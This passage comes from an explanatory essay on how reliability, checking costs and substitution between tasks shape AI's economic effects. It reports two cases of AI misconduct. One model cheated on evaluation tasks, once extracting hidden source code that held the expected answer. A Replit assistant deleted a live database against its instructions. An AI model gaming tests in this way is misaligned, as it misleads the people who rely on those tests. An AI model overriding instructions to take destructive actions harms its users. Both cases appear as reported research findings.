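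How much the remaining gap matters to an employer depends on whether anyone can tell in advance which short tasks the system will fail.

### Test tasks and everyday work

METR's software tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a computer can judge the result of most of them. METR compares AI with people new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. An experienced employee would often be faster because they already know the code. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a computer runs tests on it.

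Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. Naam, an author and investor, compared data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 80% horizon for real research work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam puts the extrapolated horizons at 33 and 41 times those lengths. The extrapolations rely on the models' scores on other tests, so errors in converting those scores into hours could explain part of the gap.

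METR's November tests also included work that a computer can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. The best recent models were close, though. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

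A model can pass automatic tests without doing the work, which is a problem for employers who rely on those tests to accept or reject it. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

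### Whether agents succeed consistently

A single test run can't show whether an agent would succeed at the same task again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, attempt every task five times. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, which involved browsing the web and working with files, and 26 customer service cases from τ-bench, in which agents could issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made software tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

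Reliability improved only slightly in two years, although accuracy rose a great deal. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and close to zero on GAIA. Agents often failed on some attempts at tasks they could solve. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its attempts at a task has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. One success is enough for a researcher who wants a proof, but a bank that processes payments needs every attempt to succeed.

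Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. This scoring makes slow progress on consistency look worse than it is, because an agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time has become more useful, but its score on that task drops from 1 to 0. The measure is still informative for an employer, who can plan around an agent that always fails at the same tasks.

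The agents' confidence matters too, because people could use it to decide which results to check. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that the confidence they report is closer to their actual success rate. But a model that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its reports are useless for finding the failures. Models generally got better at distinguishing their successes from their failures in customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it.

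The experiments used only two sets of tasks, a narrow basis for conclusions about AI agents in general, and they predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Other work suggests that a better model may not remove every cause of inconsistent results. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) attributes this inconsistency to chance during execution, differences in the agent's behaviour, and ambiguous instructions. If a client's request has two reasonable readings, even an excellent agent may choose differently on different days.

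Firms can decide in advance how much inconsistency they will accept. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before testing begins and keeping the measures separate, so that a good average can't hide a bad result on one of them, such as attempts at prohibited actions.

### The break-even success rate

How reliable a system must be depends on what the alternative costs. Suppose an attempt by AI costs c, checking the result costs v, and a person would charge h for the task. The check catches every failure, and a person then does the task from scratch. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of trying it first is

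c + v + (1 − p) × h

This is less than h whenever

p > (c + v) / h

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate. If a person costs $100 for a task and an AI attempt costs $5, the break-even rate is 25% when checking the result costs $20 and 65% when it costs $60. With $20 checks, a system that succeeds half the time reduces the expected cost from $100 to $75. A system can therefore save money even if it is less reliable than the person and fails in most of its attempts.

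The formula explains why AI can spread quickly in some fields while it is still unreliable. If a program can check a result for almost nothing, as with many mathematical proofs, the break-even rate in the example drops to 5%. If checking means repeating most of the work, as with a literature review in which any of 200 citations could be wrong, the break-even rate may exceed 95%. If checking costs more than $95, AI cannot save money, however reliable it is.

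The employer can also let the system try again instead of calling a person. With $20 checks and a 50% success rate, a success takes two attempts on average and costs $50 in total. This works only if the failures are random. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks METR examined, and retrying tasks like those would waste money.

A failed attempt may also save the person some work. If correcting it costs $50 instead of $100, the break-even success rate when each check costs $60 falls from 65% to 30%. But failures can also create work, and Rabanser and colleagues mention an incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

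### When nobody checks

If nobody checks the work, each failure costs the employer whatever damage it does. Call this loss L, and assume for the moment that the person never fails. Using AI then pays if

c + (1 − p) × L < h

If each failure loses $10,000, and a human still costs $100 and the system $5, the system must succeed more than 99.05% of the time to be worth using. If the job has 20 independent steps, each step must succeed about 99.95% of the time.

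People also fail, and if the person fails 1% of the time, the reliability threshold drops to about 98%. A system that costs less than the person, fails no more often, and does no more damage when it fails is worth using however large the loss from a failure. So beating humans can be enough when it means failing less often. But the comparisons behind most claims that AI beats people, including those in GDPval, measure which piece of work experts prefer.

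Checking is often worthwhile even when a system is very reliable. In the example, a $20 check pays for itself until the success rate reaches about 99.8%. But an imperfect check can be worse than it seems. If the system succeeds 80% of the time and the checker misses one failure in 20, one job in 100 goes wrong unnoticed. This adds $100 to the average cost of a job, which eliminates the entire saving.

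It is also hard to establish that a system is reliable enough. A system with a true success rate of only 99% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Some industries set standards far stricter than a few hundred trials could confirm. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

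If the risk of failure is the same in every hour, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. To handle an eight-hour task with 99% reliability, a system would need a 50% horizon of about 550 hours. At the current rate of doubling, systems would reach that in about 16 months. This rough calculation is optimistic, since the risk doesn't seem to be constant, and it applies only to software tasks with checkable answers. But it suggests that 99% reliability is not necessarily far off for that kind of work, and METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend.

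### When partial automation is cheaper

A firm can also automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model this option by letting the firm choose how accurate a system to buy. They find that partial automation is often the cheapest choice, even when full automation is technically possible.

Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. Models improve predictably with more data, training and size, but each improvement requires a larger increase in these. Suppose that halving a system's error rate always quadruples its cost. If a system with 20% errors costs $1,000, one with 10% errors costs $4,000 and one with 5% errors costs $16,000. Going from 20% to 10% costs an extra $300 per percentage point, while going from 10% to 5% costs an extra $2,400 per point. If each point saves the firm $1,000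 in wages, it should stop at 10% and have people deal with the remaining errors.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much human work a model saves at a given accuracy. They used entropy, a measure of uncertainty, because people take longer to make decisions when the outcome is more uncertain. For example, a worker sorting parts into eight equally likely types faces 3 bits of uncertainty. If a model narrows the options to two, still equally likely, 1 bit remains, so on this reasoning the worker has about a third of the work left.

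They applied the model to computer vision, in which AI interprets images. They identified 420 O*NET tasks in 263 occupations that involve it and surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts about the accuracy each task requires. They concluded that an individual firm could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these visual tasks, mostly by automating tasks partially.

The 11% figure depends heavily on who bears the cost of development. A small bakery would never recover the cost of training its own system to spot badly shaped loaves. But if one company developed the system and sold it to every bakery, each bakery would pay only a small part of the cost. When Li and colleagues spread the costs over the whole economy, the share worth automating rose sharply, and firms chose more accurate systems that left only a small part of each task to people. Developers of today's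 general models already sell the same model to millions of customers, so 11% is probably too low for tasks these models can do without special training.

Their results mean that the share of tasks at which a system beats people can overstate or understate how much work it would take over. A system might beat people at half of all tasks, but many of those tasks might be too small or too varied for any firm to automate profitably. It could also take over much of the work in tasks where it loses to people overall.

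### What cheaper models change

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold each year. The price of answering a question on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell even faster, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Capable models can already be cheap compared with a salary. In September 2026, the newsletter Latent.Space put the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an AI engineer at under $6 an hour.

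But a 13-fold fall in the price of an attempt, from $5 to 38 cents, hardly changes the thresholds in the example:

| How the employer uses the system | Break-even rate at $5 per attempt | Break-even rate at $0.38 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that cost $20 | 25% | 20% |
| Checks that cost $60 | 65% | 60% |
| No checks, $10,000 loss per failure | 99.05% | 99.00% |

Lower prices matter more when attempts are expensive. In the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, and the projects were worth about $600 on average. If it spent the full amount, it would need to succeed at 25% of the projects to break even, not counting the cost of checking, and it succeeded at 15.8%. At one-thirteenth of the price, it would need only about 2%. Checking would then become the main expense, and at the same 15.8% success rate, a client could spend roughly $83 per project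 on it and break even.

Cheap models could also reduce the cost of checking, since a firm can have a second model review the first one's work. This is risky when both models miss the same kinds of errors. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as human judges did. A system that could identify its own doubtful results would be a better solution. Suppose it fails at 10 jobs out of 100 and flags 20 as uncertain, including nine of the failures. Checking only the flagged jobs, at $20 each, saves $1,600 compared with checking all 100 and lets one failure through. That is worthwhile if a failure costs $500, but not if it costs $10,000. This approach also depends on the system's ability to identify doubtful results, which Rabanser and colleagues found had not improved on GAIA.

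Lower prices don't remove liability either. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2024 report that a tribunal in British Columbia confirmed companies remain liable for what their chatbots tell customers. A firm could buy insurance or ask the AI developer to accept the risk, but the insurer or developer would charge for the expected losses and might insist on human checks. In some work, the law or a contract also requires a qualified person to review and sign the result. If that review costs $60 on a $100 task, even a free system that never failed would save the employer only $40.

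## What economic models say about automating half of all tasks

If AI makes half of all tasks very cheap, the economic gain depends on how much the other half holds back output. Most tasks are worth little without others. An architect's drawings, for example, don't house anyone until builders do their work. Economists therefore can't estimate the effect of automating half of all tasks by adding up what employers would save on each one.

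### Inside a single job

In the O-ring theory of production, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, one bad part can ruin the whole. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The qualities of the tasks multiply, so halving the quality of one task halves the value of the whole job.

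Suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the job is the four qualities multiplied together. With two hours for each task, the value is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If AI takes over two of the tasks at the same quality, the worker can spend four hours on each of the others, and the value quadruples to 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64, although the AI is no better than the worker at any task. If the AI did its two tasks only half as well as the worker, the value would still be 16. Quality rarely doubles when people spend twice as long on a task, so the effect is usually weaker than in this example, but it can occur in many jobs.

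Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. They conclude that workers' income can rise when AI automates only part of a job, because automation makes the remaining tasks more valuable. They also find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together or none, even if machines improve gradually, because automating one task changes the gain from automating the others. If tasks depend on each other in this way, counting the tasks in a job that are exposed to AI overstates how many workers it will displace.

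The Stanford economist Chad Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that there are more radiologists now than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work. Jones thinks that automating 75% of the tasks in a job can raise wages, while automating all of them lowers wages, as he expects will happen to Uber drivers. An AI system that beats humans at half of all tasks could therefore have very different effects depending on whether those are half of the tasks in every job or every task in half of the jobs.

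The order of the tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and then check the result themselves. AI can also do several consecutive steps as an "AI chain", passing its output from one to the next, and a person then checks only the final result.

One of their examples is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI could do the three middle steps as a chain, with the data scientist checking only the report. Suppose each check costs $20, running the AI costs almost nothing, and the AI starts again whenever its work fails a check. If the AI finds usable data 90% of the time, using it for this step alone costs about $22 in checks on average, so a person who could do the step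 for $10 would be cheaper.

But suppose AI already does the analysis and the report, and gets both right 90% of the time. Checking those two steps costs about $22 on average. If the AI also searches for the data, the success rate of the whole chain falls to 81% and the average cost of checking rises to about $25. The search adds less than $3, so the firm should give it to the AI, although the person would be cheaper if the search were the only step.

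Because of chaining, two systems with the same task coverage can also differ greatly in value. In a ten-step job, a system that beats humans at five consecutive steps needs one check, while a system that beats them at every other step needs five. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can delegate the research, slides and examples together, because they all come before the lecture. A tutor does similar work between the student's questions, so there is less to gain from delegating it.

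To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined human ratings of which O*NET tasks AI could help with and records of how people use Anthropic's models. They also had a GPT model arrange each occupation's tasks into a sequence of steps. The steps that AI carried out tended to be next to each other. Among occupations where AI could help with the same share of steps, those where these steps were more scattered used AI for substantially fewer of them. People were also more likely to use AI for a given kind of step in occupations where they used it for the neighbouring steps. These results fit the theory, but neighbouring steps are often similar kinds of work, and the GPT model may have placed similar steps together.

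In this model, small improvements in AI may change very little until the system can reliably complete a longer chain of tasks. A firm may then reorganise the whole job. Economic statistics could therefore show almost no effect for some time and then change quickly.

### A formula for the whole economy

In Demirer and colleagues' model, each firm needs every step, so extra output from one step can't replace another. The economy as a whole is more flexible, because firms use AI in different ways. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even if some tasks become infinitely productive. If σ is 1 or more, one infinitely productive task is enough to make output infinite.

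Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a formula for how much an economy gains when AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Let X be the output of the tasks that AI will take over and N the output of the remaining tasks. Total output Y satisfies

Y^ρ = aX^ρ + bN^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The constants a and b reflect how important the two groups of tasks are. In competitive markets, a group's cost share, the fraction of GDP that goes to it, equals the group's term divided by Y^ρ. If the tasks in X have a cost share of s, then bN^ρ = (1 − s)Y^ρ.

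When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. As X grows without limit, X^ρ shrinks to zero and its term disappears. The new level of output, Y′, therefore satisfies

Y′^ρ = bN^ρ = (1 − s)Y^ρ

Solving for the gain gives

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The gain depends only on the cost share of the automated tasks and on σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | GDP after automating half of GDP | GDP after automating a third of GDP |
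|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 times | 1.11 times |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 or more | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity (σ) of 0.3 as their baseline. At that value, infinite productivity in half of the economy raises GDP by 35%, as much as 15 years of ordinary 2% growth. That would be very welcome but not comparable to the industrial revolution. At 0.75, the same system makes the economy eight times as large, which might well be comparable. An argument that AI will be transformative because it can do half of all tasks therefore also needs a claim about σ.

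The column for a third of GDP is closer to what people usually mean by automating half of all tasks. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP and the owners of capital receive the rest, so a system that took over half of all work, weighted by wages, would cover about a third of GDP. Jones and Tonetti use this share for the automation of all cognitive work. In their baseline, infinite productivity in software, which accounts for about 2% of GDP, would raise GDP by less than 1%.

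Jones made a similar calculation for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. He found that replacing all cognitive labour, which he counted as 50% of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%, according to Conversable Economist, a blog by the journal's managing editor. The formula gives this figure at an elasticity of 0.2. Automating a third of GDP at an elasticity of 0.3 gives almost the same gain, but only because the larger share and the lower elasticity in Jones's case happen to offset each other.

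An AI system that beats humans at half of all tasks would probably raise output by less than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes infinite productivity at the automated tasks. With σ at 0.5 and half of GDP automated, a tenfold increase in productivity at those tasks raises total output by a factor of 1.82, compared with 2 for an infinite increase. Going from ten times human productivity to a million times would therefore add little. But the formula leaves out changes that would increase the gain, such as workers moving to the tasks AI can't do.

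### Machines have passed the halfway mark before

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in the US private business sector in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. If that is right, machines passed half of all tasks in the sector around 1970. Growth did not speed up, as average US income has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years.

Their explanation is that growth depends on the cost share of the automated tasks, not on their number. They write the growth of total factor productivity, which is output growth that more workers and more capital can't explain, as

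productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline covers improvements in people's abilities at each task, plus any other source of growth. For private business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti estimate that the baseline was about −0.1% a year and that machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Capital received 35% of income on average, so productivity growth was about −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 = 1.2% a year.

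As more tasks were automated, capital gained income from them, but machines also became so cheap that each automated task took up less of GDP. These effects roughly cancelled out between 1950 and 2000, when capital's share of income went from 35% to 33% even though the number of automated tasks more than doubled. By 2023, capital's share was 42%. People earned the other 58% from the 19% of tasks they still did, so the average human task earned about six times as much as the average automated one.

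Productivity growth still depended on machines spreading to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had improved at their actual rate but had never taken over any task they weren't already doing in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Making machines better at the same tasks soon stops helping, because the other tasks hold output back. By the same reasoning, an AI system that only kept improving at the half of tasks where it already beat humans would add less and less to growth, while one that learned new tasks could keep adding to it.

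The estimates of automation are the weakest part of this history, and Jones and Tonetti call their own measurement "heroic". They considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They asked it to list at least 100 tasks that were essential both in 1950 and today and that people could in principle do. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task by a given year, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the results, weighting every task equally.

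The conclusions depend heavily on the estimated rate of automation. If automation had proceeded at half that rate, the estimate of how much faster machines improved than people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Both figures are lower bounds, but 0.1 is too small to show that machines were responsible for most of the growth.

Their list is also fixed, so it leaves out work such as repairing computers, which didn't exist in 1950. They treat most new work as a new way of doing an old task. A farmer who guides a tractor by satellite, for example, is still tilling the soil. This is a reasonable simplification, but it means their 81% isn't comparable to an AI system's task coverage, which depends on what people do for a living today. If a half-coverage system took over half of the tasks on their list that people still do, the share done by machines would rise from 81% to about 90%. That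 would take about 40 years at the average historical rate, under 2% of the remaining tasks each year, so AI could matter mainly by making the change much faster.

### Simulations of the next few decades

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. In their model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the larger economy can spend more on research, which produces more ideas. Automation therefore leads to more automation, but the tasks that still need people slow this process.

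The model uses two rates of machine improvement. The first continues the historical rate in the private business sector. The second assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where they outpaced people by 9.5 percentage points a year.

| Simulation | Version of March 2026 | Jones's slides of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| History continues: income in 2060, compared with steady growth | 13% higher | 15% higher |
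| Computer-like progress everywhere: growth in 2040 | Nearly 10% a year | 13% a year |

In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti had estimated a 19% gain by 2060 if historical trends continue. The exact figures aren't settled, but growth accelerated slowly in all three versions. The acceleration is faster in the newer simulation of rapid progress. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that the version with 13% growth uses an elasticity of 0.2 instead of 0.3. A lower elasticity would slow growth by itself, so other changes to the model must have more than offset this.

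Long-run growth depends on whether some tasks always need people. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. In the March version with computer-like progress, income becomes infinite before 2060, meaning that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at those tasks. If past trends continue, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years.

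In this model, an AI system that could do half of all tasks but never learned the rest could therefore make an economy richer, but it couldn't permanently raise its growth rate. In the fast simulations, the share of tasks that machines can do keeps rising, so they don't describe such a system.

Bayesian Investor, a blogger, thinks growth will reach at least 30% by 2040, mainly because robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030. If so, the elasticity will hardly matter, because the tasks that limit output will no longer need people. The blogger also notes that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. If this forecast is right, the economy will spend so little time with only half of all tasks automated that models of partial automation will hardly matter. But the forecast is about robots and full automation,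 so it doesn't show that a system limited to half of all tasks would have a similar effect.

Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era. He thinks it will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His argument is about how long the gains will take. He warns that the harms could come sooner, because damage to one essential link can have severe effects.

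### Models that predict faster growth

In an article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett asked what would happen if AI automated all remote work and nothing else. He used an estimate that people could do 34% of O*NET tasks remotely, and assumed that half of the displaced workers would move to in-person jobs. AI would increase the amount of remote work 100 to 1,000 times, perhaps through tens of billions of digital workers in data centres. GDP doubles in his pessimistic case and grows more than tenfold in his optimistic one. Over a decade, average growth would be more than 7% a year in the first case and more than 25% in the second.

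The formula above reproduces Barnett's pessimistic result. With Barnett's elasticity of 0.5, automating tasks with a cost share of 34% gives a gain of 1.5 times. Moving half of the displaced workers to the other tasks increases the number of people doing them by about a quarter, which raises the gain to about 1.9 times. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the same calculation gives only 1.5 times, so Barnett's pessimistic case is more optimistic than their baseline.

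His optimistic case uses an elasticity of 10, at which the economy can easily make up for a shortage of physical work with more remote work. His main evidence comes from the pandemic, when about a third of US workers switched to working from home but GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Part of that drop happened because millions of people stopped working altogether. He argues that GDP should have fallen much more if remote and in-person work were poor substitutes. A model he fitted to the data gave an elasticity of 12.9, though he warns against relying on the exact figure.

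The pandemic is weak evidence for such a high elasticity. The shift to remote work showed that people could do many of the same tasks from home, but it hardly tested whether extra accounting could make up for missing nurses, farm workers or lorry drivers, most of whom kept going to work. Barnett acknowledges that many tasks may instead have been suitable for remote work all along. He replies that AI could then automate more of the economy, so the effect would be large in either case. But this changes the cost share and leaves the elasticity as it was. If the share were one half and the elasticity 0.5, the formula would give a doubling of GDP before any workers moved, not a tenfold increase.

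Barnett also uses a review of 682 estimates of how easily workers with and without higher education can replace each other. Most of the estimates were between 1 and 3, but the reviewers thought the true value was closer to 4 after correcting for publication bias. This is better evidence, but it concerns types of worker rather than types of task. A language model without a robot body can't stack shelves when a shop is short of staff, as a graduate could.

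He took his pessimistic value from studies of food, which starving people can't replace with other goods. The comparison is reasonable for tasks that are truly essential. His own historical examples show that either outcome is possible. Mechanisation reduced agriculture to 1–2% of US GDP, but it made textiles a much larger part of Britain's economy during the industrial revolution.

The same organisation's GATE model (2025) simulates how investment in computing power leads to better AI, how AI takes over tasks, and how much of the extra output people reinvest. In its simulations, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. This can be consistent with the small gains in Jones and Tonetti's formula, because the formula gives a total gain rather than a yearly growth rate. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 30% of GDP raises output by 43% in the formula. If that happened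 within two years, growth would be about 20% a year. Growth would have to continue at that rate to be transformative, which would require AI to keep taking over tasks or the economy to keep building far more capital.

Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) published modest, substantial and extreme economic scenarios for the years to 2030 through the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In their model, AI raises productivity and displaces workers, who have to search for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year.

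The extreme scenario is close to one in which AI beats humans at half of all cognitive tasks. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, half of it accounts for a sixth. At an elasticity of 0.3, making that half infinitely productive would raise GDP by only 8%, about half a year's growth in the scenario. Most of the growth in Jones and colleagues' scenario must therefore come from things the static formula leaves out, or from a higher elasticity.

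Economists who study smaller changes estimate much smaller effects. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate, in a reply to Acemoglu, of 0.7 points.

### Where the models part ways

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links, the essential tasks that limit total output. Whether weak links matter as much as Jones and Tonetti think depends partly on the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

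Jones and Tonetti have evidence that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. Computing power has become vastly cheaper since the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are also nearly always below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite one review's preferred estimate of 0.3, and other estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these figures, because firms can replace labour by automating new tasks as well as by using more of what machines already produce.

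But the predicted gain varies widely even within this range. For tasks that make up half of GDP, the formula gives a gain of 1.35 times at an elasticity of 0.3 and about 5 times at 0.7. Economists also estimate elasticities from fairly small changes in prices and quantities, and nobody has observed an economy in which half of all work became almost free. Firms that can't easily replace a task over a few years may find ways to do without it over 30. For instance, a builder who can't automate bricklaying can order finished walls from a factory.

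Using a single elasticity is also a simplification, since some tasks are much harder to do without than others. The economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth to continue, from supplementary work, which isn't. Two systems that each beat humans at half of all tasks could therefore affect growth very differently. If one fell short at sport, live music and waiting tables, those gaps might hardly slow growth, but a system that couldn't repair power lines or build data centres would soon run into limits.

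Displaced workers also make a large difference. The static formula ignores them, although Jones and Tonetti's full model lets workers move between tasks. Suppose AI takes over half of all work, measured by wages, which is worth a third of GDP. If the people who did that work move to the other half and do it as well as those already there, the number of people doing the remaining work doubles. If firms also double the machines and buildings used for that work, its output doubles.

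| What happens after AI takes over half of all work | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers and capital stay where they are | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Displaced workers do the remaining work | 1.48 times | 2 times | 4.7 times |
| Firms also double the capital for the remaining tasks | 2.4 times | 3 times | 6.8 times |

At an elasticity of 0.3, moving the workers and doubling the capital raises the gain from 19% to about 140%. At the historical pace of automation, the change would take 40 years and add about 2.2% a year, which is close to ordinary growth. If the whole change took five years, it would add about 19% a year.

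Five years would be very short for such a change. The table assumes that a displaced accountant becomes as good a nurse or electrician as the people already doing those jobs, which would take years of training if it happened at all. Barnett's assumption that half the displaced workers move is more cautious. Doubling the capital stock also means building as many machines, factories and other structures as the economy already has. Firms could pay for some of this from the extra output, but construction includes many of the physical tasks that AI may not be able to do.

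Investors would have good reason to try to automate the remaining tasks, because scarce essential tasks earn high returns. In the static formula, all income goes to the tasks that AI hasn't taken over. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, models a similar effect for data. When tasks are poor substitutes, capital flows disproportionately to those with little data, even though machines improve at a task as they gather data on it, and automation keeps spreading.

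Inventors have the same incentive to work on bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that researchers would presumably change direction as machines became able to do more, and that they left this out when calculating what would have happened without new automation since 1950. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues model the economy as a network in which innovations in one field help others, and find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. AI that automated research could speed this up and is a separate route to transformation. Even without it, a system that beat humans at half of all tasks would free many engineers and scientists to work on the tasks it couldn't do.

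## Whether a small set of tasks could be enough

A system could beat humans at very few tasks and still change the world if those tasks produced better AI. O*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation, so a system that could do only the work of software developers and computer researchers would cover around 40 of the 18,838 tasks listed, or 0.2%. If the system's owner could use it to build other systems that did the remaining tasks, the share it could do itself would be a very poor measure of its effects.

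Todd names six abilities that he thinks matter most for AI's transformative potential. Only two of them involve a majority of tasks: doing most economically important remote work at no more than the cost of a skilled person, and doing most economically important work of every kind, including manual work, more efficiently than people. The other four are automating coding, AI research, scientific research, and the production of what AI depends on, such as chips, solar panels and software. Among his reasons are that automated coding would bring in money for further research, and that AI that could build its own chips and power supply might set off explosive industrial growth. In early 2026, Todd thought that AI had none of the six abilities. He put the chance of AI that can automate AI research arriving before 2029 at about 25%, and thought fully general AI could follow soon after.

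Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields like those in their GDPx test. They may be right, but a trillion dollars a year is less than 1% of world output. High revenue from a few fields wouldn't amount to an industrial revolution unless something in those fields spread to the rest of the economy. AI research is the most plausible candidate for that.

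### From coding to everything else

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, divides the research route into milestones.

| Milestone | What it requires | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Software engineering at an AI company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | AI research |
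| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Its lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher | AI research |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | It is at least as good as the top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional | Virtually all cognitive tasks |

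The route starts with coding because AI researchers spend much of their time writing programs and running them as experiments. With an automated coder, they can test many more ideas, though they still choose which ones. Once AI can make those choices well, a company can run as many automated researchers as its computers allow, and each better model helps develop the next one faster, which is called recursive self-improvement. The company can then use the improved models to work on the tasks AI still does badly.

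None of the milestones refers to half of all tasks. They go from one field to nearly all cognitive work, and a system that covers half would fall somewhere in between. Suppose AI beats people at 50% of cognitive tasks and gains 15 percentage points a year. It would reach 95% in three years, or in less than four months if AI research went ten times as fast.

The early milestones are less demanding than their names suggest. A company's engineers might be able to complete 100 projects a year without AI, while AI alone could complete 110 and the two together 300. If the company had to choose between them, it would keep the AI, which would therefore count as an Automated Coder, even though dismissing the engineers would cut output by almost two thirds.

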